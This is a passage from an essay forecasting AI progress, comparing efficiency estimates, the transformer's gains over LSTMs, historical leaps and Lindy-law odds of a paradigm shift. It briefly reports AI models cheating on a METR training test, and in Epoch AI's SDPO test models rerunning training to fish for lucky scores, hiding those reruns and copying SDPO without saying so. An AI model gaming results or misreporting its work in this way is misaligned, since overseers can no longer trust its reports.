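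Models are also weak at judging research, which METR tested in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR asked models to design a new test for AI models, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rates the best recent designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

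In an earlier METR test, models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which enthusiasts already compete. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The person who runs the competition thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle but many were unoriginal, and called most of them parameter tweaking. The models also tried to cheat several times. The test is closely related to Byrnes's argument, since a new learning method would be an extreme case of a better way to train. On this test, the models of early 2026 were competent assistants but had few original ideas.

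The gap between tests and ordinary work is also large. METR rates a model by how long people need for the tasks it can complete, and that length has been doubling about every four months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such ratings with what OpenAI and Google reported about tasks their own employees set. An extrapolation from benchmark scores suggests that the best model in September 2026 could complete tasks that take people 26.7 hours, four times out of five. That is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure at Google (about 9 minutes).

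Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading, but his own figures may understate what models can do. If more than a fifth of the tasks that employees set are impossible as stated, no model could succeed four times out of five on tasks of any length. Employees also leave out background that a colleague would know, whereas test designers write everything down. But an AI would have to cope with instructions like these to outperform large organisations, so the gap is a real shortfall even if it is smaller than Naam thinks.

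### What experts expected

The survey that sceptics of scaling cite most often is out of date. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published answers from 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before most of the gains from reinforcement learning, the drop in OpenAI's loss, and any of the proofs described here. Respondents may also have disagreed about what "scaling up current approaches" includes. Someone who expected reasoning models to succeed, but considered them a new approach, could have voted with the majority. The survey is good evidence that scepticism was mainstream among researchers in early 2025, but weak evidence of what the same people would say now.

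Predictions are more useful than opinions, though few were precise. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked back at his reasons for expecting very fast progress that year. Such progress might have meant that by August, when he was writing, models could complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time on METR's tests, but they fell short. The length of tasks models could complete had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and even much larger training runs had brought no very large jump.

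| Who and when | Expectation | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 2025 | Pretraining is not reaching a plateau | Right, judging by OpenAI's loss |
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | Very fast progress in 2025 is plausible | Faster than before, but not by much |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can do | Over 110 times too high for real work at OpenAI and Google, by Naam's count |
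| Byrnes, 2025 | LLMs will help research only as search engines and programming tools do | Wrong in mathematics |
| Sutskever, 2025 | The next large gains will come from ideas more than from scale | Unclear, since OpenAI has not said what lowered its loss |

Optimists made better predictions about pretraining and mathematics, and sceptics about practical work. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. Someone who had known in 2025 that OpenAI's loss would fall to 0.76 could not have worked out that models at about that level would settle famous problems in mathematics, or that OpenAI's staff would still find AI unreliable on tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

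## Whether advances come as rare leaps or many small steps

Developers can lower a model's loss by spending more on computing or finding better methods. People who expect a breakthrough think a better method can suddenly deliver years' worth of ordinary progress. Their critics think useful methods accumulate in small steps, so nobody gets far ahead. Researchers have measured how fast methods improve and, in some cases, traced the improvement to particular ideas.

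### Measuring better methods

Researchers compare the algorithmic efficiency of methods by the computing power each needs to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 3 × 10^20 operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10^20, efficiency has tripled. To estimate the yearly rate, researchers can pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the computing power required to reach it has fallen, or they can fit a formula that relates performance to computing power and release date across many models.

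Both approaches lack data because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, shows how badly the first approach can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the computing power to train. If training efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

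Ho collected estimates from his team, from Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and from Aaron Scher. He also gives his own best guess, which covers later stages of training as well as pretraining.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's team, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho's team, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
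| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Genewein and colleagues take their range of three to six from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho's team, and from earlier work on image recognition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six. *A Rosetta Stone* also compared individual pairs of models and got anything from 2 to 400 times a year, but Ho's team considers that method quite unreliable. Whitfill has pointed out that such studies wrongly treat all companies as equally good at any given time. Ho concedes that this alone could make the true rate up to nine times slower than one of his papers found. The rate can't be stated much more precisely than "several times a year."

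### Taking the improvements out again

Genewein and colleagues attribute these gains mostly to many incremental changes, not to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

Researchers wanted to explain an estimate by Ho's team that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the modern design was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains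 together.

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 / C^0.093

C is the number of operations used in training. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as C grows. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the results to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

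| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 11.7 | 100% |

The second row is the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues made in 2022, which also brings larger gains at larger scale. Two ideas therefore account for 88% of the total. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, the total gain might be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

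The total depends on a very long extrapolation. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the two big changes made up most of the progress in every variant the team tried. The experiments left out improvements in training text, which matter a lot. When Patel and Han combined the text and training recipes of 2025, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year over the 2019 text and recipes, or about 15-fold in six years. This is again less than the 44-fold gain they would get by multiplying the separate gains.

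The switch to transformers in 2017 can look like years of steady progress because their advantage over LSTMs grows with computing power. Byrnes gives a hypothetical example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the amount of computing power. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, the usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms had stayed the same since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with the mixture of experts, a recent kind of transformer that uses only part of the network for each token. Its efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

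So the smooth trend that Genewein and colleagues describe is compatible with a few large leaps, because computing power grew smoothly. But I would not go as far as "two ideas and nothing else", because Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the mixture of experts also gains more at larger scale, by 7 times in one and 20 times in the other.

### Why a leap can look small at first

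The two fitted curves cross at about 10^13 operations, which an H100 chip can perform in a hundredth of a second. Below that, the LSTM would be the better design. By the same curves, a transformer trained with 10^14 operations matches an LSTM trained with about 2.5 times as many, and at 10^18 operations the ratio rises to about 90. The crossing point is only a rough estimate because it lies well below the range of the experiments. Still, someone who compared the two designs on a tiny compute budget could easily have missed the transformer's advantage.

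In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found part of the reason. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but did worse on later ones. An LSTM must compress all the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can access that text directly. This access helps little if the model is too small to use distant words.

Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Heavy filtering of training text may be one of them. Forethought describes a paper which found that filtering helps small models, but that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all.

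The available hardware also limits how much an advance of this kind can achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training computation to exploit them. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithms wouldn't have its full effect until more chips were available.

### The transformer's rivals

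Since 2020 researchers have revived the recurrent idea in Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, which all save computation by keeping a memory of fixed size. The saving is modest for short texts and grows for longer ones. According to *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), a Mamba model with a billion parameters uses about 18% less computation than a transformer on passages of 8,000 tokens. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that, for a fixed amount of computation, the best size for a transformer shrinks markedly as passages get longer, because more of the computation goes into comparing tokens, while the best size for an xLSTM hardly changes.

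The fixed memory is also their weakness, as it was for the LSTM. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that transformers can copy very long sequences exactly, while a model with a fixed memory eventually runs out of room. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) reports that the largest transformers still match or beat Mamba and RWKV on broad tests, although its examples, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, date from 2024. It adds that the alternatives use current chips less efficiently and have less of a track record above 100 billion parameters.

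In 2026 the most promising designs are hybrids, such as Jamba and Nemotron-3, which alternate transformer layers with Mamba layers. They perform about as well as pure transformers and cost less to run on long texts. But nobody has shown an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM.

### A race to train GPT-2

The best-documented case of progress by small steps is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Contestants race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of text, using eight H100 chips. Everyone publishes their code, so each contestant can start from the current record-holder's version.

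METR (2026) counted 77 training-speed records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up, so each record was on average about 4% faster than the last. With help from an AI model, METR sorted the records by how original they were. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newer software library, together produced about a 21-fold speed-up, and deeper ideas produced the remaining factor of about 1.5. One deep idea was Muon, a new way to calculate the corrections to a network's connection strengths. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, were later trained with it.

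Progress was uneven. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by another 20% in three months (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*). By May 2026 each gain was tiny. Three Yale students tried dozens of ideas that failed before they cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds (djdumpling, *modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). In the same month, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described two AI agents that ran about 10,000 experiments on a related contest to reach the target in the fewest training steps. The better agent cut the human record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

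However, the contest's rules make a leap unlikely. They fix the text and the size of the model, so an idea that helps only at a larger scale would not win. Gundlach studied the contest in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* and found no gain that clearly grows with scale, and some that may not carry over to larger models. He estimates that efficiency at this size improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026.

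The total cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen faster. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who put it at about $43,000 for the largest GPT-2 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better training text by 8, better learning algorithms by 5, and software that uses the chips more fully by 2.5. If he is roughly right, the drop came from several ordinary improvements multiplied together, none of them a breakthrough.

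### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for leaps in all kinds of technology. It measured each leap by how many years ahead of the previous trend it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If the record is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the leap is 95 years.

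Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. Only 12 had a jump of a hundred years or more that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend.

| Trend | Event | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive power per unit of weight | Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 years |
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 years |
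| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 years |
| Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | A new ceramic, 1987 | 140 years |
| Errors in image recognition | AlexNet, 2012 | Less than 10 years |
| Strength of the best chess program | None from 1984 to 2018 | Less than 10 years |

These figures overstate how common leaps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain one. Even so, large, clear jumps accounted for only 14% of the progress in an average trend. An earlier survey by Katja Grace, who later led AI Impacts, found that algorithms for chess, Go and several other problems mostly improved fairly smoothly, in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) relays her warning that the rates of progress she found were probably optimistic, since people keep better records of problems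 that are going well.

Some apparent jumps result from gradual progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years before 1919, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping. Once their range reached about 1,600 miles, the earlier improvements in speed produced a sudden jump in the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. A new learning method could similarly surprise people by improving steadily for years while LLMs remained better at everything useful, then passing them within months.

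The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, also depends on how fast the previous trend was. Explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years before nuclear weapons multiplied their power by more than 2,000. AI improves so fast that a similar leap would equal far fewer years of progress. If efficiency triples each year, a hundredfold gain is only about four years of progress, and a ten-year jump would require a 59,000-fold gain. By this measure, even the transformer was not a ten-year jump. AlexNet's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition data to compare it with.

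### Could a simple idea still be waiting?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that a small team could make the sort of sudden leap to superintelligence that Byrnes expects. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expects more gradual progress, and the two debated the question in 2021. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says the typical objection from Christiano's side is that if a much more powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. On this view, a field with this much money and talent is likely to find a crude version first and then improve it in public.

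Byrnes's example of suitcase wheels is a weak answer to this, but he also mentions the nuclear chain reaction, which is a better one. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and split atoms without realising it. Leading physicists took more than four years to work out what had happened, which shows that a strong field can overlook something very important. But turning the discovery into a bomb took another six and a half years and a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so the example gives much less support to Yudkowsky's small-team scenario.

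In a modest example from AI, the leading laboratories divided their computing budgets badly between model size and training text from 2020 to 2022, and correcting this required no new invention. Byrnes suggests that they missed the mistake because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs. This fits Christiano's picture fairly well, since researchers found the error soon after it began to matter. Forethought similarly argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a terrible version would be hard to miss, because it would be about a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM.

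Byrnes's own prediction is harder to defend on these grounds. An idea that works only at large scale can stay hidden because few people can afford to test it. But he expects a method that reaches human level on something like one gaming chip, which thousands of researchers can afford. Each year that none of them finds it should count somewhat against his prediction. His best reply is still that a partial copy of the brain's algorithm might do nothing impressive until it was complete.

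Byrnes also uses part of Christiano's view against him. He associates Christiano with the idea that people working on a given kind of machine learning soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, and he agrees with it. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, have been worth only about a factor of ten. He argues that if a new paradigm matured as quickly, there would be little time between its first good result and its full power. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and the transformer needed years of growth in computing power before its advantage became so large.

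### How large a leap is plausible

Dario Amodei has said that leading companies regularly find small improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes ones of about 2x, and very occasionally ones of about 10x. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was larger, at about 77x at 2017 budgets.

| Sudden gain in efficiency | Years of algorithmic progress at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | Years of growth in effective compute at 10 times a year |
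|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 100 times | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 12.6 | 7.7 | 6 |

A new method 10 to 100 times as efficient as current ones would therefore have a precedent, and a company with a large computing cluster could exploit it quickly. OpenAI's drop in loss in 2026 may include a smaller gain of this type. A thousandfold gain is conceivable if, like the transformer's, it builds up as computing power grows.

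Byrnes expects a much bigger leap. He imagines training a human-level system with about 2 × 10^22 operations. Training runs of 10^26 operations, roughly the upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026, use 5,000 times as many and have not produced what he would call AGI. No advance in machine learning has brought a gain of that size all at once. Nuclear weapons came close, with a 2,000-fold increase in explosive power, but they drew on a newly discovered source of energy.

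## Estimating when a paradigm shift might come

The dates of past discoveries give only a rough idea of when the next might come. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning began. He applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. He therefore expects another advance as big as the transformer in about nine years and one as big as deep learning in about sixteen. He gives the first a 25% chance of coming within three years and the second a 25% chance of coming within five.

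### Where the Lindy figures come from

Alexander doesn't derive these figures, but they follow from the assumption that today is a random moment in the paradigm's life. Suppose the paradigm has lasted t years so far and will last T years in all. The fraction of its life that has passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Something will replace the paradigm within s more years if T is no more than t + s, which is the same as saying that t/T is at least t/(t + s). The chance of that is

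1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

For the transformer, t is 9, so the chance is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. For deep learning, t is 16, and the chance reaches 25% after 5.3 years.

These estimates are extremely wide. The chance of a successor always reaches 25% after a third of the paradigm's present age and 90% only after nine times its age. For the transformer, the formula gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years and a 10% chance that none will come for 81 years.

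The astrophysicist Richard Gott published this argument in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and worked out a 50% chance that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. People retell this prediction because it came true, so it is poor evidence for the method. Gott used only the wall's age, and someone who knew more about East Germany might have made a better prediction. Knowledge of AI might likewise improve on an estimate based on age alone.

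Alexander thinks Lindy's law probably overestimates the wait. Easy discoveries run out, but he says fields also attract more researchers, and the two effects usually keep the time between advances about constant. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems are starting to join them. But he offers no measurements showing that the effects balance, and most of the new researchers are improving LLMs rather than looking for a replacement.

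### A constant rate

Another simple model treats paradigm shifts as random events that arrive at a steady average rate. If there are r shifts a year on average, the chance of at least one in the next s years is

1 − e^(−r × s)

Counting deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017 as paradigm shifts gives two in 16 years, so the rate r is 0.125 per year. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−0.375), or about 31%.

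| Years from now | Lindy, from the transformer | Lindy, from deep learning | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% | 31% |
| 6 | 40% | 27% | 53% |
| 9 | 50% | 36% | 68% |
| 30 | 77% | 65% | 98% |

The models give fairly similar estimates for the next few years, but their estimates diverge after that. With a constant rate, the chance of a shift is about 12% in any year, no matter how long it has been since the last one. Under Lindy's law, the transformer has a 10% chance of being displaced in the next year, but if it lasted another 30 years, its chance of being displaced in the following year would be only 2.5%.

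The constant-rate model treats the rate as known, though two events are too few to estimate it precisely. Someone who started with no opinion about the rate, and averaged over all the rates that could have produced two shifts in 16 years, would estimate a 29% chance of another shift within three years and 59% within nine. The same averaging with one shift and the nine years since it gives exactly Lindy's formula, so Lindy's law is a constant-rate model for someone who has seen only one shift.

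### What counts as a shift

The estimate depends more on which events are counted than on which formula is used. The count of two shifts in 16 years begins in the year of a shift, which makes shifts look more frequent. If the period begins just after deep learning arrived, there has been one shift in 16 years, and the chance of another within three years drops from 31% to 17%. Alexander's family tree of methods also includes chat training in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. Adding these to the original two gives four shifts in 16 years and a 53% chance of another within three years.

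Reasoning models could reasonably count as a paradigm shift. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning. But it is hard to date even this recent shift or to say which change defined it. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more computation for each answer, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

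Anyone who excludes reasoning models because they still use deep neural networks and gradient descent has to exclude the transformer too, since it also uses both. On that strict definition, the last shift was deep learning itself, and the Lindy estimate is a 25% chance of another shift within about five years. Deep learning's starting date is also open to argument. Alexander puts it in 2010, but counting from AlexNet's success in 2012 would give a 25% chance within 4.7 years. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the standard way to apply gradient descent to networks with several layers, in 1986, and counting from then would give a 25% chance within 13 years.

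Byrnes's 2025 guess that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away looks fairly confident beside these figures. Lindy's law, applied to deep learning in that year, gives only a 37.5% chance that a successor will arrive in that range, with a 25% chance that it will arrive earlier and a 37.5% chance that it will arrive later.

### From invention to use

A new method also takes time to become useful. Google's researchers published the transformer five years before ChatGPT came out. With a similar delay, only a method invented in the next four years could have its effect by the end of 2035. Lindy's law gives a 31% chance of a transformer-sized invention in that time. If the delay were one year, the window would be eight years and the chance 47%.

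Alexander expects a shorter delay next time, because the laboratories already have the computing power. He says that if someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, a leading laboratory could quickly train models the size of a human brain with it. This seems right for a method that suits today's chips, but the wait can be long when the hardware isn't ready. AlexNet came 26 years after the 1986 work on backpropagation.

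The idea behind the next paradigm may also exist already. Any list of shifts drawn up today will leave out an idea from, say, 2024 whose importance nobody has noticed. If there is such an idea, the only remaining wait is for people to recognize its importance, and a formula based on the dates of famous inventions will overestimate that wait.

### Whether AI will find the successor

The dates of past paradigm shifts would be a poor guide to the next one if AI took over the search for it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a direct test of whether AI can do this, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI's researchers chose a recent training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave a strong existing method to two models that had never seen the SDPO paper and asked them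 to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, apparently by copying older techniques. But its method slowed training, and when the researchers compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with a technique that did not improve performance.

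Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. If a useless method's score typically varies by one point between runs, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the method is. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. An AI company that used such systems to look for a new paradigm would have to check many false discoveries.

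Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, but it still did not match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

SDPO is a modest improvement to one stage of LLM training. Models that could not find it, and could not fully reproduce it when they knew about it, were probably a long way from finding a replacement for deep learning. The test's compute budget was not obviously too small, either. If the GPUs were H100s running at full speed, 3,000 hours comes to about 10^22 operations, half of what Byrnes thinks would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.

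The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the models. Epoch AI picked a human method that had worked, while most human attempts to invent a new method fail. Nobody has measured how an ordinary research team would do with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet. The test also covered only one technique. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

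The companies are more optimistic, though they word their claims carefully. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said in June that Claude can now do the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That leaves the shifts themselves to people. In November Pachocki went further, writing, as quoted by overfeed.news, that there could "conceivably" be an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to the one in mathematics. Lorica takes him to mean better training algorithms that AI helps to discover. Such advances would make networks better at predicting text, so they could greatly speed up progress without replacing the paradigm.

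A larger research workforce might also run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, thinks the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace rules out the strongest versions of this worry, but he still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow research later. Some methods, like the transformer, show their full advantage only in large training runs, and a million automated researchers could miss such a method if they had only enough computing power for small ones.

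### Dated forecasts

In November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That would still fall short of ASI, which has to outperform whole organisations of experts.

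They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. By their reading, AI alone had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They then extrapolated several trends and got dates for the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028.

Their forecasts have moved quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates were only slightly earlier and that they were somewhat more confident. Three months later, one report about one company changed the forecast sharply. They were right to respond to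 strong evidence, but a forecast that moves this far in three months could move back. In the typical run of their model, AI in September 2026 already judged which research was worth doing as well as an average human researcher. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's test, although Anthropic may have had better models by then than the ones Epoch AI tried.

Most of these methods extend current trends and don't separately predict a new paradigm. If the 1.7-fold speed-up also applied to the search for a new paradigm, the next three years would contain 5.1 years of research at the old pace. The constant-rate estimate for those three years would rise from 31% to 47%. The Lindy estimate would rise from 25% to 36% for the transformer and from 16% to 24% for deep learning. This assumes that AI helps with radical ideas as much as with small improvements, which Epoch AI's results give reason to doubt.

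Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis gave even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, but he attached no date to them. The timing depends heavily on whether one or two are missing. If big ideas arrive at a constant rate of two every 16 years, the chance of getting at least one within nine years is 68%, but the chance of getting at least two is only 31%. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* recounts a bet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that someone will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, but Altman doesn't say when.

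Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, are split over whether the first AGI will be a transformer. One undated price in Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* implies a 44% chance, and another on Manifold implies 51%. The remaining probability is not the chance of a paradigm shift, because a model counts as a transformer if it mixes information between tokens mostly by attention, a method of comparing different parts of the input. An LLM made mostly of Mamba layers might therefore not count, while a LeCun-style world model built on attention would count even though it isn't an LLM.

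### The wager on the transformer

In 2022 the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush, another computer scientist, that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The transformer was then five years old, so by Lindy's law each had roughly even odds of winning.

With less than a month to go, Frankle looks very likely to win. The leading language models are still nearly all transformers, and the strongest challengers are hybrids that contain transformer layers. One commenter on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* asked whether a hybrid such as Jamba would count. "Transformer-like" seems broad enough to include it, which helps Frankle.

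The traders were less sure than this suggests. Two undated snapshots of the Manifold market show Frankle's side at 56% and 64%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 13 people gave his side a 72% chance when will_aldred and elifland asked whether transformers would still lead on most language tests that day. One Manifold trader stopped betting against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly switch from looking for new architectures to working on reinforcement learning. If they did, the transformer has lasted partly because fewer people tried to replace it.

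A win for Frankle would be weak evidence about the future, because a single event with even odds does little to test the rule that produced those odds. It would also provide no evidence about reinforcement learning, which transformed the leading models during the bet without affecting its outcome.

### Combining the two routes

ASI could come from present methods or from a successor, and a forecast has to allow for both. The following figures are illustrative.

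Suppose there is a 60% chance that present methods are enough for ASI and, if they are, a 70% chance that they produce it by 2035. That contributes 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percentage points. In the other 40% of cases, ASI needs a new paradigm. Suppose the chance of a shift within six years is 40%, the Lindy estimate for the transformer, and that half of such shifts lead to ASI by 2035. The other half take too long to develop or turn out not to be enough. This adds 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 8 points, so the total chance of ASI by 2035 is 50%.

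| Change to the assumptions | From present methods | From a new paradigm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Chance of a shift is 27% (Lindy, from deep learning) | 42% | 5% | 47% |
| Chance of a shift is 53% (constant rate) | 42% | 11% | 53% |
| 50% chance that present methods are enough | 35% | 10% | 45% |
| 30% chance that present methods are enough | 21% | 14% | 35% |

The choice between Lindy's law and a constant rate changes the total by only a few percentage points. Confidence in present methods matters far more. Even if present methods have just a 30% chance of being enough, they contribute more to the total than a new paradigm does, because a new paradigm would have to arrive, work and scale up within nine years.

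The calculation leaves out cases in which present methods could reach ASI, but only after 2035, and a new paradigm reaches it first. Present methods are sufficient but too slow in 18% of cases (0.6 × 0.3). If a new paradigm had the same one-in-five chance of arriving and producing ASI by 2035 in those cases, they would add nearly 4 percentage points to the estimate.

Automated research could raise this estimate considerably. LLMs that can't become superintelligent themselves might still be good enough to find a method that leads to superintelligence. If they raised the chance of a paradigm shift within six years to 80%, and three quarters of such shifts led to superintelligence in time, the new paradigm would contribute 24 percentage points instead of 8. Most of that increase would go to companies that can run huge numbers of automated researchers, so a lone inventor's chances would improve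 little.

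## What became of past claims of secret breakthroughs

Someone may already have found a successor to today's methods and be hiding it. Researchers have kept major discoveries secret before, but many other people have announced breakthroughs they did not have.

### Real advances that stayed secret

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in an internal paper that a shared secret key was unnecessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

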